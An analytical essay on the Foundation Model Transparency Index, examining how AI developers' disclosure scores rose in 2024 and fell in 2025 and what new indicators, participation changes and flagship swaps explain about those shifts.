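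Some of the new material also went into the companies' own documentation, where customers who have never heard of the index can read it. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and Aleph Alpha and Stability AI made large changes to theirs.

Developers earned 51% of the available points on computing, up from 17%. Seven developers earned the point for training compute, up from none, and six companies disclosed new information about it. Four disclosed new information about their energy use, and AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed their carbon emissions for the first time. AI21 Labs reported 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Writer reported 207 tonnes.

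Writer probably understated its chip hours by half. It reported 910,000, half of what its hardware and training time imply, and its energy figure also suggests an undercount. It reported using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Over 910,000 hours, that's almost 900 watts per chip, but an A100 is rated for at most about 400. Over twice as many hours, it's about 450 watts, which is reasonable once the rest of the server is included. Writer's disclosure was detailed enough for an outsider to work this out.

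Developers' share of the available points on data labor rose from 17% to 50%. Aleph Alpha, for instance, disclosed that all its data workers were its own employees, working in Germany and protected by German labor law. But much of the gain came from developers that had little to disclose. BigCode, Microsoft and Mistral reported using no data workers outside their own organizations, which earned each of them all seven points, including the one for wages. Together they earned 21 of the group's 49 points on the topic.

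It's useful to know that a company didn't hire outside workers, but that doesn't show how other companies treat the outside workers they hire. The other 11 developers earned 36% of the points, which is still about twice the 2023 figure. Among developers that disclosed using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them.

Developers also explained more about their rules. Their score on usage policy, which covers who may use a model and for what, rose from 44% of the points to 76% in the table of scores (the paper's text gives 57%). Their score on rules for how the model itself should behave rose from 23% to 69%. Bommasani and colleagues called this a relatively light lift, since a company only has to state its policy and how it enforces it.

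### What stayed closed

Of the 100 indicators, 96 were satisfied by at least one developer, up from 82 in 2023. The four that nobody satisfied were all about impact: which industries use the model, how many people it affects, which countries its users are in, and reports on how people use it. Developers earned only 15% of the points on impact, compared with 11% in 2023. Most of these points came from eight developers describing how they monitor use. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Google described a way for people harmed by their models to seek redress, which no developer had done in 2023.

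Access to training data was the only topic on which the overall percentage fell, from 20% to 7%. Two of the ten developers had given outsiders access to their data in 2023, and only BigCode did so in 2024. Aleph Alpha wrote that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it had none to share.

Developers described their training data a little more fully, earning 34% of the points, up from 20%. Still, six of the fourteen earned no more than two of the ten points. BigCode was the only developer to earn the points for describing who created the data, its copyright status, its licenses and the personal information in it. Stanford CRFM (2024) listed most of these among the areas with no real progress, along with tests of whether companies' safeguards work.

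More developers described their models' risks and safeguards than published evaluations of them. Twelve described their model's risks and eight gave examples, but only five earned the point for evaluating accidental harms such as bias, and only four for evaluating deliberate misuse. Ten described their safeguards, but four published an evaluation of them.

By contrast, developers earned about 90% of the points for describing what their models can do, giving basic facts such as the kinds of input they accept, and providing documentation for customers. A company has to explain these things to sell its model. Developers therefore made less progress in the second edition on the information they have the least commercial reason to publish, with computing as the main exception.

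### How much of the rise came from new disclosure?

The average score rose by 20.9 points before rounding, of which only about two came from changes in the list of developers. Without Cohere and Inflection, which scored below average, the 2023 average would have been 39.4 instead of 37. The eight developers scored in both years gained an average of 18.9 points, and adding six new developers lowered the 2024 average by 0.3 points.

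New disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise. Without them, the 14 developers would have averaged just under 44, still 7 points above the 2023 average. Part of that 7-point difference comes from the departure of Cohere and Inflection. The rest probably includes information that the researchers overlooked in 2023, information that companies published between the two editions for their own reasons, and ordinary documentation for new models. The published averages aren't enough to measure each of these effects separately.

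Two-thirds is only a rough estimate, because the 14.2 points are an average for all 14 developers, and six of them had no earlier score. New disclosures added about 200 points across the group. About 100 of those went to AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, and made up roughly half of their scores. These three companies sell mainly to businesses, and none was among the best-known AI companies. The other 11 developers gained about nine points each.

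The index led developers to disclose new information, almost by definition, because the researchers counted a disclosure as new only if it came through their process or in response to it. Half of the new-disclosure points came from three fairly small companies, so the 21-point rise in the average could easily have misled readers into thinking the whole industry had become more open.

### Three models scored twice

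Five of the eight returning developers had a different flagship model in 2024, which makes their gains hard to interpret. Hugging Face's 32-point gain, for example, comes from comparing BLOOMZ with StarCoder, which a different collaboration, BigCode, released in May 2023. That was five months before the first ranking, so whatever BigCode published at the time can't have been a response to the index.

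AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI kept the same models and gained 50, 6 and 1 points respectively. Their average gain of 19 points matches that of the five developers that changed models, but none of the three had a gain close to that average.

OpenAI gained one point, its only change since 2023. It told the researchers that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough, and that this implied it couldn't detect text from GPT-4. OpenAI published almost nothing new about GPT-4 despite seven months of publicity and an invitation to disclose more.

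The small gains at Meta and OpenAI suggest that asking companies for information, rather than searching for it, didn't raise scores much by itself. If the researchers had missed dozens of disclosures in 2023, both companies' scores should have jumped once the companies could point them out. But this evidence covers only two companies, and the researchers had probably read their documents more closely than those of smaller developers.

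AI21 Labs is a useful check because it was smaller and hadn't contested any of its scores in 2023. At least 45 of its 75 points in 2024 rested on new disclosures, so at most 30 rested on information that was already public, compared with 25 in the first edition. The 2023 search had therefore missed little, and nearly all of the company's 50-point gain came from new disclosures. All 21 of its upstream points were new.

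### Why AI21 Labs did it

AI21 Labs explained its improvement in a post on its website. It wrote that companies had been asking every AI provider for more transparency, "and we listened." It said it had made a concerted effort to document and share more for the second edition. It listed its 75 points beside the lower scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and said the result set it apart in a crowded market. It also claimed the highest score of any commercial general-purpose model, but did not mention that Aleph Alpha had the same score.

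This fits the researchers' theory that a ranking can influence companies through their customers. AI21 Labs was competing for business clients against much better-known companies, and it could show those clients a high score from Stanford. The post is marketing, so it isn't strong evidence of what the company's managers were thinking. But even if they cared only about sales, they evidently thought a good score would help.

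AI21 Labs may also have risked less by disclosing details of Jurassic-2 than it would have with a newer model. Jurassic-2 was more than a year old when the company wrote the post, so competitors had less to gain from the details. The company was already promoting Jamba-Instruct as its latest and most advanced model, and said it looked forward to submitting it in the next round.

### Returning developers and newcomers

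Bommasani and colleagues also compared returning developers with newcomers, as Raji and Buolamwini had done with face recognition companies. The eight returning developers averaged 58.3 points in 2024, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5.

This looks like evidence against the index. If being ranked in 2023 had made companies more open, the returning developers should have been ahead. They also had practice, having already gone through the indicators once and had the chance to contest their scores.

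But the newcomers weren't a real control group. They could read the indicators and the 2023 scoring decisions before they wrote their reports, and they knew their scores would be public. They had the same chance to add new information, and Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half of their points that way. If the prospect of a public score makes companies disclose more, it should have affected both groups, so their averages could be equal even if the effect was large.

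Nobody knows what the newcomers would have scored in 2023, either. They averaged 57.5 in 2024, which would be a bigger improvement than the returning developers made if the newcomers had started at 30, but a much smaller one if they had started at 50.

The groups are also too small for the near-tie to rule out a real effect. Scores ranged from 41 to 85 among the returning developers and from 33 to 75 among the newcomers. With this much variation and only 14 companies, chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven or eight points in either direction, which could cancel out a real effect of that size.

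Finally, both groups include only companies that agreed to take part. A company that expects to score badly, or that doesn't want to disclose anything, has good reason to decline. Cohere and Inflection, which did not return in 2024, had averaged 27.5 in 2023, well below the 39.4 of the eight that did. If both had stayed in the index and kept their old scores, the original ten developers would have averaged 52 in 2024, a rise of 15 points instead of 21. Either company might have improved its score, however.

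Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the index, in combination with other pressures, likely contributes to greater transparency. The new disclosures support that, but they don't show how much of the change came from companies having been ranked and how much from their being asked for information. If the team had repeated its 2023 search before sending invitations, it could have seen what companies had published on their own after seeing their first scores, including the two companies that declined to take part.

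## December 2025: new indicators and fewer reports from developers

Seven companies sent transparency reports for the third edition, half as many as in 2024, and most of the questions they answered were new. The researchers drafted the questions in early 2025, collected reports in May and June, and scored them over the summer. They announced the results on December 9 in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' full paper in 2026.

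### A mostly new test

In the 2025 edition, 55 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. The researchers made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. The index's advisory board and several outside researchers reviewed the list. One outside reviewer was Nathan Lambert, lead author of the 2023 critique from open-model researchers.

Developers could earn points on some of the old indicators with answers that Wan and colleagues now consider useless. For example, a developer could get credit for describing a capability by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it aimed for in post-training, the stage when a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Seven of the thirteen developers did so.

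The old indicators were also vague about what makes a test reproducible. The new standard requires developers to publish the code and the exact prompts they gave the model. This partly addresses the objection of the 2023 critics, who had argued that researchers call a project transparent when others can reproduce it. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met the standard for tests of capabilities, only IBM met it for tests of risks, and no developer met it for tests of safeguards.

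Other changes made points easier to earn. Developers had often disclosed nothing about where their data came from, so the researchers stopped asking for every source. They now ask for the five largest sources of each kind, such as public datasets or licensed data, and largely let companies choose how to rank them.

A developer can also earn some points by explaining what it doesn't know. A company that trains its model on rented computers may be unable to measure their energy use, so it gets the point if it describes the missing information and names the company that has it. The researchers usually also award the point when a contract forbids disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point for disclosing how it pays for licensed data, although a contract prevented it from discussing one of its four suppliers. Anthropic called the same information proprietary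 and got no point, because it didn't cite a contract.

This is fairer to companies that depend on suppliers, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A point can now mean either that a developer published a fact or that it gave an acceptable reason for not publishing it. In 2024, AI21 Labs cited a contract and received no point for labor protections.

Merging indicators made points harder to earn. A developer used to earn separate points for disclosing its model's inputs, outputs, size and architecture. These are now one indicator, "basic model properties", and a developer that leaves out the size gets no point. Similarly, a developer has to disclose all of its data workers' pay, location and protections to earn one point.

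Many of the new indicators cover subjects that had become more important since 2023. Developers now have to name the main sources of their synthetic data (training data generated by AI models) and explain what they used it for. Five indicators are about usage data, such as how much people use the model and in which countries. Another covers the protocols the model supports for connecting AI agents with other software.

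The researchers also added questions about the companies themselves, including how they organize their staff, who reviews a model before release, and how they protect whistleblowers. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organization chart for the people working on their flagship model. Nine developers published a roadmap of upcoming models or products. A roadmap can help a company attract investors, and publishing one adds as much to its score as disclosing the size of its training data.

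### Who took part and who declined

The team contacted 23 companies in late April 2025. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer agreed to send reports, and all seven had done so the year before. Bommasani and colleagues reported a participation rate of 30%, down from 74% in 2024.

The two percentages come from different lists of companies. The 2025 list was longer and included companies such as Apple and Nvidia that had never taken part, and none of these newcomers sent a report. But the longer list only partly explains the fall in participation, because Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI had all reported in 2024 and didn't in 2025.

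This time the researchers also included six companies that sent no report, preparing the reports themselves because they considered these companies especially important. They chose Anthropic and xAI because both build some of the most advanced models, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney because it makes images, and Mistral to represent Europe. No earlier edition had scored a Chinese company. A Chinese-speaking member of the team read the material that DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't published in English.

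The other ten companies received no score. Stability AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI never replied. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Wan and colleagues count ten companies in this group but name only these nine.

Wan and colleagues give three of the companies' reasons, without saying which company gave each one. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, but the three highest-scoring developers all sell mainly to businesses.

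A company could still avoid a low score by declining to take part, unless the researchers scored it anyway. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia avoided one this way.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic didn't send a report in 2025, but it replied at length after seeing its initial scores. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* therefore combines passages researchers found in public documents with Anthropic's own answers. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

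Anthropic also objected to the merged indicator on basic model properties. It said it had published most of the required information about Claude 4, except the model's size and architecture, and should either get the point or be scored on each part separately. The scorers followed their own rule and kept the score at zero. Anthropic's complaint was reasonable, though, because a developer that disclosed none of these properties would also have scored zero.

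The scorers were strict about other partial answers too. Anthropic had announced that Google and Amazon both supplied it with computing power, but it got no point because it hadn't made clear which of them it used for Claude Opus 4. It got no point for another indicator because it described standards for its data workers' wellbeing but not their pay.

Anthropic finished with 46 points, outscoring every other company that hadn't sent a report and four of the seven that had. It earned only three of the 34 upstream points but 43 of the other 66. Wan and colleagues write that they can't tell whether Anthropic put more or less effort into the index than in 2024. DeepSeek also sent no report but responded to its first scores.

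### Searching with an AI agent

For the six companies without reports of their own, the researchers searched public sources as they had in 2023. They also built an AI agent, a program in which a language model runs searches and reads documents on its own. The agent used Claude 4, which was also the model they were scoring Anthropic on. It could run up to ten web searches per indicator, but only on sites controlled by the company being scored, such as its website and its Hugging Face pages.

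The team then compared the agent's findings with its own. The table shows the average number of indicators per company for which the agent or the team found more relevant information.

| Group | Agent found more | Team found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Model | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Downstream | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| All 100 indicators | 13 | 8 |

The agent did best on downstream indicators, where information is often spread across many web pages. It did worse than the researchers on upstream indicators, which usually require close reading of a few technical documents. For Alibaba, the agent found more information than the researchers for 14 downstream indicators but missed information for eight upstream ones.

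The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and recognizing it often took expert knowledge. People set every published score. The 13 indicators per company show that a careful search by experts can overlook a lot, but the team would not necessarily have missed 13 points per company without the agent, because finding more information doesn't always earn another point. Claude 4 is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to what a newer agent would miss.

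### The response phase and final scores

All 13 companies, including those that hadn't sent reports, had a week to reply to their initial scores, and their replies often led to longer discussions. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, mostly because companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators each. A few of the changes came from the team's efforts to make scoring consistent.

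The average change of 9.71 points probably covers only the seven companies that sent reports. Seven whole-number changes totaling 68 points give that average, but no 13 whole-number changes do, so the figure can't cover all 13 companies. If it covers the seven, their average score rose from 44 to 54 during this phase.

| Developer | Flagship model | Open weights | Who prepared the report | Score |
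|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Yes | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 31 |
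| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | Team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Team | 14 |
| Average | | | | 41 |

These are the final scores. A few passages in the paper still give earlier ones, such as 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta. All 13 reports are available from Stanford CRFM (2025).

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition and raises the average considerably. The other twelve developers averaged 36. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. The reports may not account for all of this gap, because companies that disclose little may also be less willing to write one.

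The scores apply to models that companies have since replaced. The seven companies that sent reports chose their flagships as of May 2025, and several developers had released newer models before the index came out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the models released by December included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

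### Results by topic

Developers earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. The next table shows the average for the larger topics, which together cover 89 of the 100 indicators.

| Topic | Indicators | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 5 | 15% |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% |
| Compute | 9 | 26% |
| Impact | 7 | 29% |
| Data acquisition | 12 | 31% |
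| Risks | 5 | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 5 | 37% |
| Model information | 4 | 38% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 40% |
| Model access | 4 | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% |
| Rules for model behavior | 4 | 67% |
| Usage policy | 5 | 69% |
| Release | 8 | 69% |
| Safeguards for products and customers | 5 | 75% |

Comparing these percentages with earlier years can be misleading, even for topics with the same name. For example, developers earned 29% of the points on impact in 2025, up from 15% in 2024, but only one of the seven impact indicators comes from the earlier editions.

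Data properties had the lowest average score of any topic. This topic covers the size of the training data, its languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could assemble the same data. Developers earned ten of the 65 available points, and IBM earned half of those. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed the size of their data. The other eight developers earned no points on this topic, including AI21 Labs, which had the third-highest total score.

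IBM and Writer each earned all nine compute points, accounting for 18 of the 30 that developers earned in total. The most common point was for naming who supplied the computers. Nine developers earned it, seven of them by naming themselves. Outside estimates suggest that the developers that disclosed the least about compute trained the models that used the most.

Ten developers disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training their models. Among the large American technology companies, only Meta and IBM disclosed any of this. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 produced 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, before counting its purchases of clean energy.

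Developers can earn points for explaining what they don't know, which probably accounts for part of Writer's and IBM's high scores on usage data. Writer earned all five points and IBM earned four, although Wan and colleagues write that no company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Both companies explained that they lacked usage information because their customers run the models. Anthropic earned three points, and Wan and colleagues call it a leader on this topic because it had published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude.

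Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero for model information. A company with a zero could still have published some facts about its model, because the topic includes the merged indicator that Anthropic contested.

As in earlier editions, developers disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about the models' dangers. Every developer except Midjourney published tests of its model's capabilities. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Of those four, all but AI21 Labs also published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

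All 13 developers earned the points for terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and rules on who may use it and for what. Companies have practical reasons to publish these. Terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, for example, and a log of changes helps customers who build products on the model.

In 2025, one or more developers earned the point for at least 97 of the 100 indicators, compared with 82 in 2023 and 96 in 2024. Six of those indicators were satisfied only by IBM.

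### Train-test overlap

No developer earned the point for reporting train-test overlap, which occurs when questions in a test also appear in the model's training data. The model may then score well because it remembers those questions rather than because it can solve similar problems. To earn the point, a developer has to measure the overlap between its training data and the tests it used, and publish the result.

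Overlap can easily happen by accident. Test designers often post their questions online, where developers may collect them as training data, and many tests use material that was already public. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues explain in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) that the same people used to choose the training data and the test questions. Now other people design the tests, and developers often keep their training data private, so in most cases only the developer can check for overlap.

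Twelve of the thirteen developers published test results without disclosing how much the test data overlapped with their training data. Customers who compare models by their test scores therefore can't tell which scores to trust. The scores may still be accurate, since the overlap may be small or a developer may have removed it before training.

The new indicator is closely tied to the index team's own research, since Klyman, Bommasani and Liang co-wrote the train-test overlap paper (Zhang et al., 2025) with four others. The paper's evidence also suggests that the disclosure is feasible. It found that developers had published their methods and overlap statistics for five models, and that they provided new information about three more when asked.

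## Why most scores fell between 2024 and 2025

The average score fell from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Wan and colleagues mention four possible causes but don't estimate how much each contributed. In 2025, the researchers scored different companies, asked mostly different questions and had to write some of the reports themselves. Some companies also published less about their newest models than they had about older ones.

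Only the last of these would mean that companies had become more secretive. The published scores show exactly how much changing the set of companies mattered. They give only a rough idea of the effects of the other three, because at most companies the questions, the model and sometimes the author of the report all changed at the same time.

### The effect of scoring different companies

Comparing the same companies in both years keeps arrivals and departures from moving the average. The scores allow several comparisons of this kind.

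| Developers compared | Number | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers scored that year | 10, 14, 13 | 37.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| Scored in both 2024 and 2025 | 9 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Scored in all three editions | 6 | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |
| Prepared their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | 7 | – | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Scored in 2024 but not in 2025 | 5 | – | 62.6 | – | – |
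| Scored for the first time in 2025 | 4 | – | – | 21.5 | – |

The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the overall drop. The other 11.1 points came from companies leaving and joining. The five that left had raised the 2024 average by 2.6 points, and the four that joined lowered the 2025 average by 8.5.

BigCode, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and Adept were in the 2024 index but not the 2025 one. BigCode had the highest score in 2024, and Aleph Alpha tied for second. Microsoft and Stability AI sent no report in 2025. The researchers also excluded any developer that hadn't released a foundation model in 2025, and they mention that Aleph Alpha had changed its business dramatically. The index doesn't show whether these five became less transparent, because the researchers didn't score them again.

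The newcomers were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI. Their low scores help show how much the industry disclosed in 2025, but they aren't evidence of a decline, since these companies had no earlier scores. xAI sent no report in either year. It therefore got no score in 2024, but the researchers scored it anyway in 2025, and its score of 14 lowered the average by about two points.

In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that volunteered a report. If they had kept that rule, the 2025 average would have been 54.1, less than four points below the 2024 average. The 2024 average probably overstated the transparency of the whole industry, and therefore the decline in 2025, because it left out five companies that sent no report. As an illustration, if each of the five had scored 25, the 2025 average for companies without their own reports, the 2024 average would have been about 49 instead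 of 58.

### Gains at two companies hid losses at seven

All nine companies that the researchers scored in both years had a new flagship model in 2025.

| Developer | Flagship in 2024 | Flagship in 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | −2 |
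| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jamba-1.6 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | o3 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Seven companies lost a combined 102 points, while IBM and Writer together gained 47. The average change of about −6 points depends heavily on those two very large gains and on very large losses at Meta and Mistral. The average would be −14.6 without IBM and Writer, or +1.6 if Meta and Mistral were left out instead.

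The average score of the six companies included in all three editions fell further, by 10.8 points, mainly because this group doesn't include IBM or Writer. All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Their average was still about seven points higher than in 2023, but only because of AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started from 25 and 12. The average for the other four, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, fell from 44.5 in 2023 to 38.3 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI, which had been first and second among the six in 2023, were last and second to last in 2025.

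Scores fell least, by 1.9 points on average, among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years. This comparison removes most of the effect of who prepared the report, but it gives IBM and Writer more weight because they are two of seven companies instead of two of nine. The other five all lost points, and their average fell from 54.4 to 42.4. The seven also chose to take part, and a company that had stopped disclosing information would have had more reason to refuse.

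None of these comparisons removes the effect of the new questions or the new models.

### The effect of missing reports

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Their average score fell from 53 to 32, and together they lost 42 points, compared with a net loss of 55 across all nine companies. The missing reports may therefore have caused most of the fall, although Mistral lost 37 of the 42 points and Anthropic only five. Anthropic had replied at length to its initial scores, and its replies probably supplied much of the information a report would have contained.

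Sending a report helps because a company can use it to disclose things it has never published, which researchers can't find by searching the web. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, 59% of the upstream indicators were ones on which only companies that had written their own reports earned points, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

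Researchers can also overlook what a company has already published. For Mistral, the AI agent that searched alongside the team found more than the team did on 12 of the 36 downstream indicators. The researchers used what it found, but Mistral's staff might have pointed out information that both had missed.

Companies that don't write reports may also publish less in general, so missing reports don't explain everything. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model's weights, its training code or a log of changes. A report shouldn't matter much for these indicators, since the researchers could find the material themselves. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, compared with 3.5 for companies without them.

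Companies without reports got about three-quarters as many points as companies with them on these six indicators, but less than half as many on the full test. This suggests that companies without reports really were less open, and that not having a report lowered their scores further. Six indicators are too few to measure either effect precisely.

Even the companies that wrote reports in both years did so under different conditions. In 2025 the researchers gave them a sample answer for each indicator for the first time. They also pressed companies to write complete answers instead of pointing to a privacy policy or technical paper. IBM followed the sample format almost throughout. These changes probably helped companies willing to put in the work and did little for the rest, which may be one reason scores spread so far apart.

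### The effect of new questions

Scoring the 2024 reports again with the 2025 indicators could have shown how much harder the new test was, but Wan and colleagues don't report doing this. The check would have been imperfect because companies hadn't yet been asked the new questions in 2024.

The new indicators appear to have lowered some scores without any change in what companies published. Developers earned about 90% of the points on model capabilities in 2024. In 2025 they earned 40%, although 12 of the 13 had published test results. No developer earned the point for train-test overlap, one of the four new indicators on this topic, so a developer that earned the other three points would have scored 75%.

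OpenAI also lost two points without becoming more secretive about what its model accepts and produces. In 2024 it earned separate points for disclosing GPT-4's inputs and outputs. In 2025 it got no point for o3 on the merged indicator for basic model properties, although o3's inputs and outputs are public and the researchers list them in their own paper.

But the new test didn't lower every score. IBM and Writer gained a lot on it, while other companies did badly. Anthropic earned 65% of the model and downstream points in both years, even though the researchers had replaced most of the indicators in both groups. The drop in its percentage score came entirely from the upstream indicators.

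Only nine indicators stayed the same, so a company could lose at most nine points on them. At least 20 points of Meta's 29-point fall must therefore have come from indicators that the researchers had added, removed or rewritten. The same is true of at least 28 of Mistral's 37 points and at least five of OpenAI's 14. These figures don't show how many points each company lost because the test changed, since a company can also lose points on a rewritten indicator by withholding the information it requires.

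### Facts that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence that companies actually disclosed less comes from the nine indicators that didn't change. Wan and colleagues compared the same companies' answers to these indicators over time. They give examples but no total score for the nine, so it isn't clear how many points companies lost by disclosing less.

| Developer | Subject | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
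|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 NVIDIA A100 chips | NVIDIA H100 chips and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Version numbers, notice to customers and time to switch | No published protocol, but a label for each model's stage of life |
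| Mistral | Open weights | Yes | No |

In every case, the two answers are about different models. The companies stopped publishing the same kind of fact about a later model, but they did not retract what they had already published. The size of Jurassic-2's training data, for example, is still available in AI21 Labs' 2024 report. For someone deciding whether to use the later model, the effect is much the same as a retraction.

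In the more serious examples, AI21 Labs and OpenAI gave no answer where they had given a clear one before. OpenAI's failure to name its computing supplier is surprising, because this is one of the easiest things for a company to disclose and most of the others named theirs.

Meta's change was milder. It reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip hours, which is more useful than the number of chips for estimating total computing power. But it didn't report the number of chips, which the indicator requires, so readers can't tell how large a cluster it used.

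People could download Mistral 7B but can't download Mistral's newer flagship, Medium 3. This makes the flagship less open, but the example doesn't involve withheld information, because Mistral said plainly that Medium 3 was closed.

AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, which it had reported for Jurassic-2. For Jamba-1.6, it instead wrote that its computing suppliers have sustainability and carbon offset programs, and linked to their websites. Readers can't work out from this how much energy the model took to train.

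Some of AI21 Labs' remaining answers became vaguer, but the company lost no points for them. In 2024 it listed 768 NVIDIA chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60 to 40 between NVIDIA and Google. Because each indicator is scored yes or no, the scores don't reflect some losses of information like this one.

However, the company earned 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its training data, more than any other company except IBM. It may have been less willing to share technical figures for Jamba-1.6, its current flagship, than for the aging Jurassic-2.

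### Meta: 60 to 31

Meta lost almost half its points, which is the strongest evidence that a company's own practices changed. In both years, Meta wrote its own report and its flagship was an open-weight model from the same family, so neither a missing report nor a move to closed weights can explain the drop.

Meta lost points across the whole index, falling from 15 to 7 upstream, from 25 to 12 on the model, and from 20 to 12 downstream. In 2024 it had been among the most transparent developers about the model itself, but in 2025 it earned one of the five points on risks and none of the five on safeguards built into the model.

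One likely reason, according to Stanford HAI, is that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The Llama 2 report had explained, for example, which kinds of content Meta considered risky: criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The indicator on how a model should and shouldn't behave stayed the same in 2025, but Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4 anywhere. Meta also stopped disclosing the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and the instructions it gave to people who created data.

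A company doesn't need a technical report to score well, because it can put the same facts in the report it writes for the index. Other companies did this, but Meta didn't publish the facts either when it released the model or when the researchers asked for them.

Meta did disclose some information about Llama 4, including the size of its training data. It earned three of the four points for model information, while OpenAI, Google and Amazon earned none. The new questions surely lowered Meta's score too, since a single year's secrecy is unlikely to account for the whole 29-point drop.

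The scores can't show when Meta's practice changed. The researchers scored Meta on Llama 2 in both 2023 and 2024, so at least 54 of its 60 points in 2024 were probably for things it had published by September 2023. They never scored Llama 3. The decline appears to have happened within a year and a half, but it could have begun soon after the first edition.

### Mistral: 55 to 18

Mistral's score fell the most, but its fall is harder to interpret than Meta's because the model being scored and who wrote the report also changed. In 2024, Mistral chose a small open-weight model and wrote its own report about it. In 2025, the researchers wrote the report and scored Mistral on a closed model that it sells through an online service.

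Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 to zero. Seven of those 15 points had come from its statement that it used no outside data workers for Mistral 7B. The same statement about Medium 3 might have earned points under the new rules too, but Mistral sent no report, so this omission could account for nearly half of the drop.

The other eight upstream points are also hard to explain as a simple change of policy. Companies that release a model's weights tend to publish more about how they built it, while companies that sell access have more reason to keep this from competitors. Mistral may have applied different standards to its open and closed models all along. In that case, its score fell mainly because the researchers switched from assessing an open model to assessing a closed one.

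Separating the two explanations would require comparing Mistral's latest open-weight model with Mistral 7B, or Medium 3 with an earlier closed model. The index scores only one model per company, so its researchers can't make either comparison. Still, if a company makes a closed model its main product, most of its customers will know less about what they're using, even if its policy on open models stays the same.

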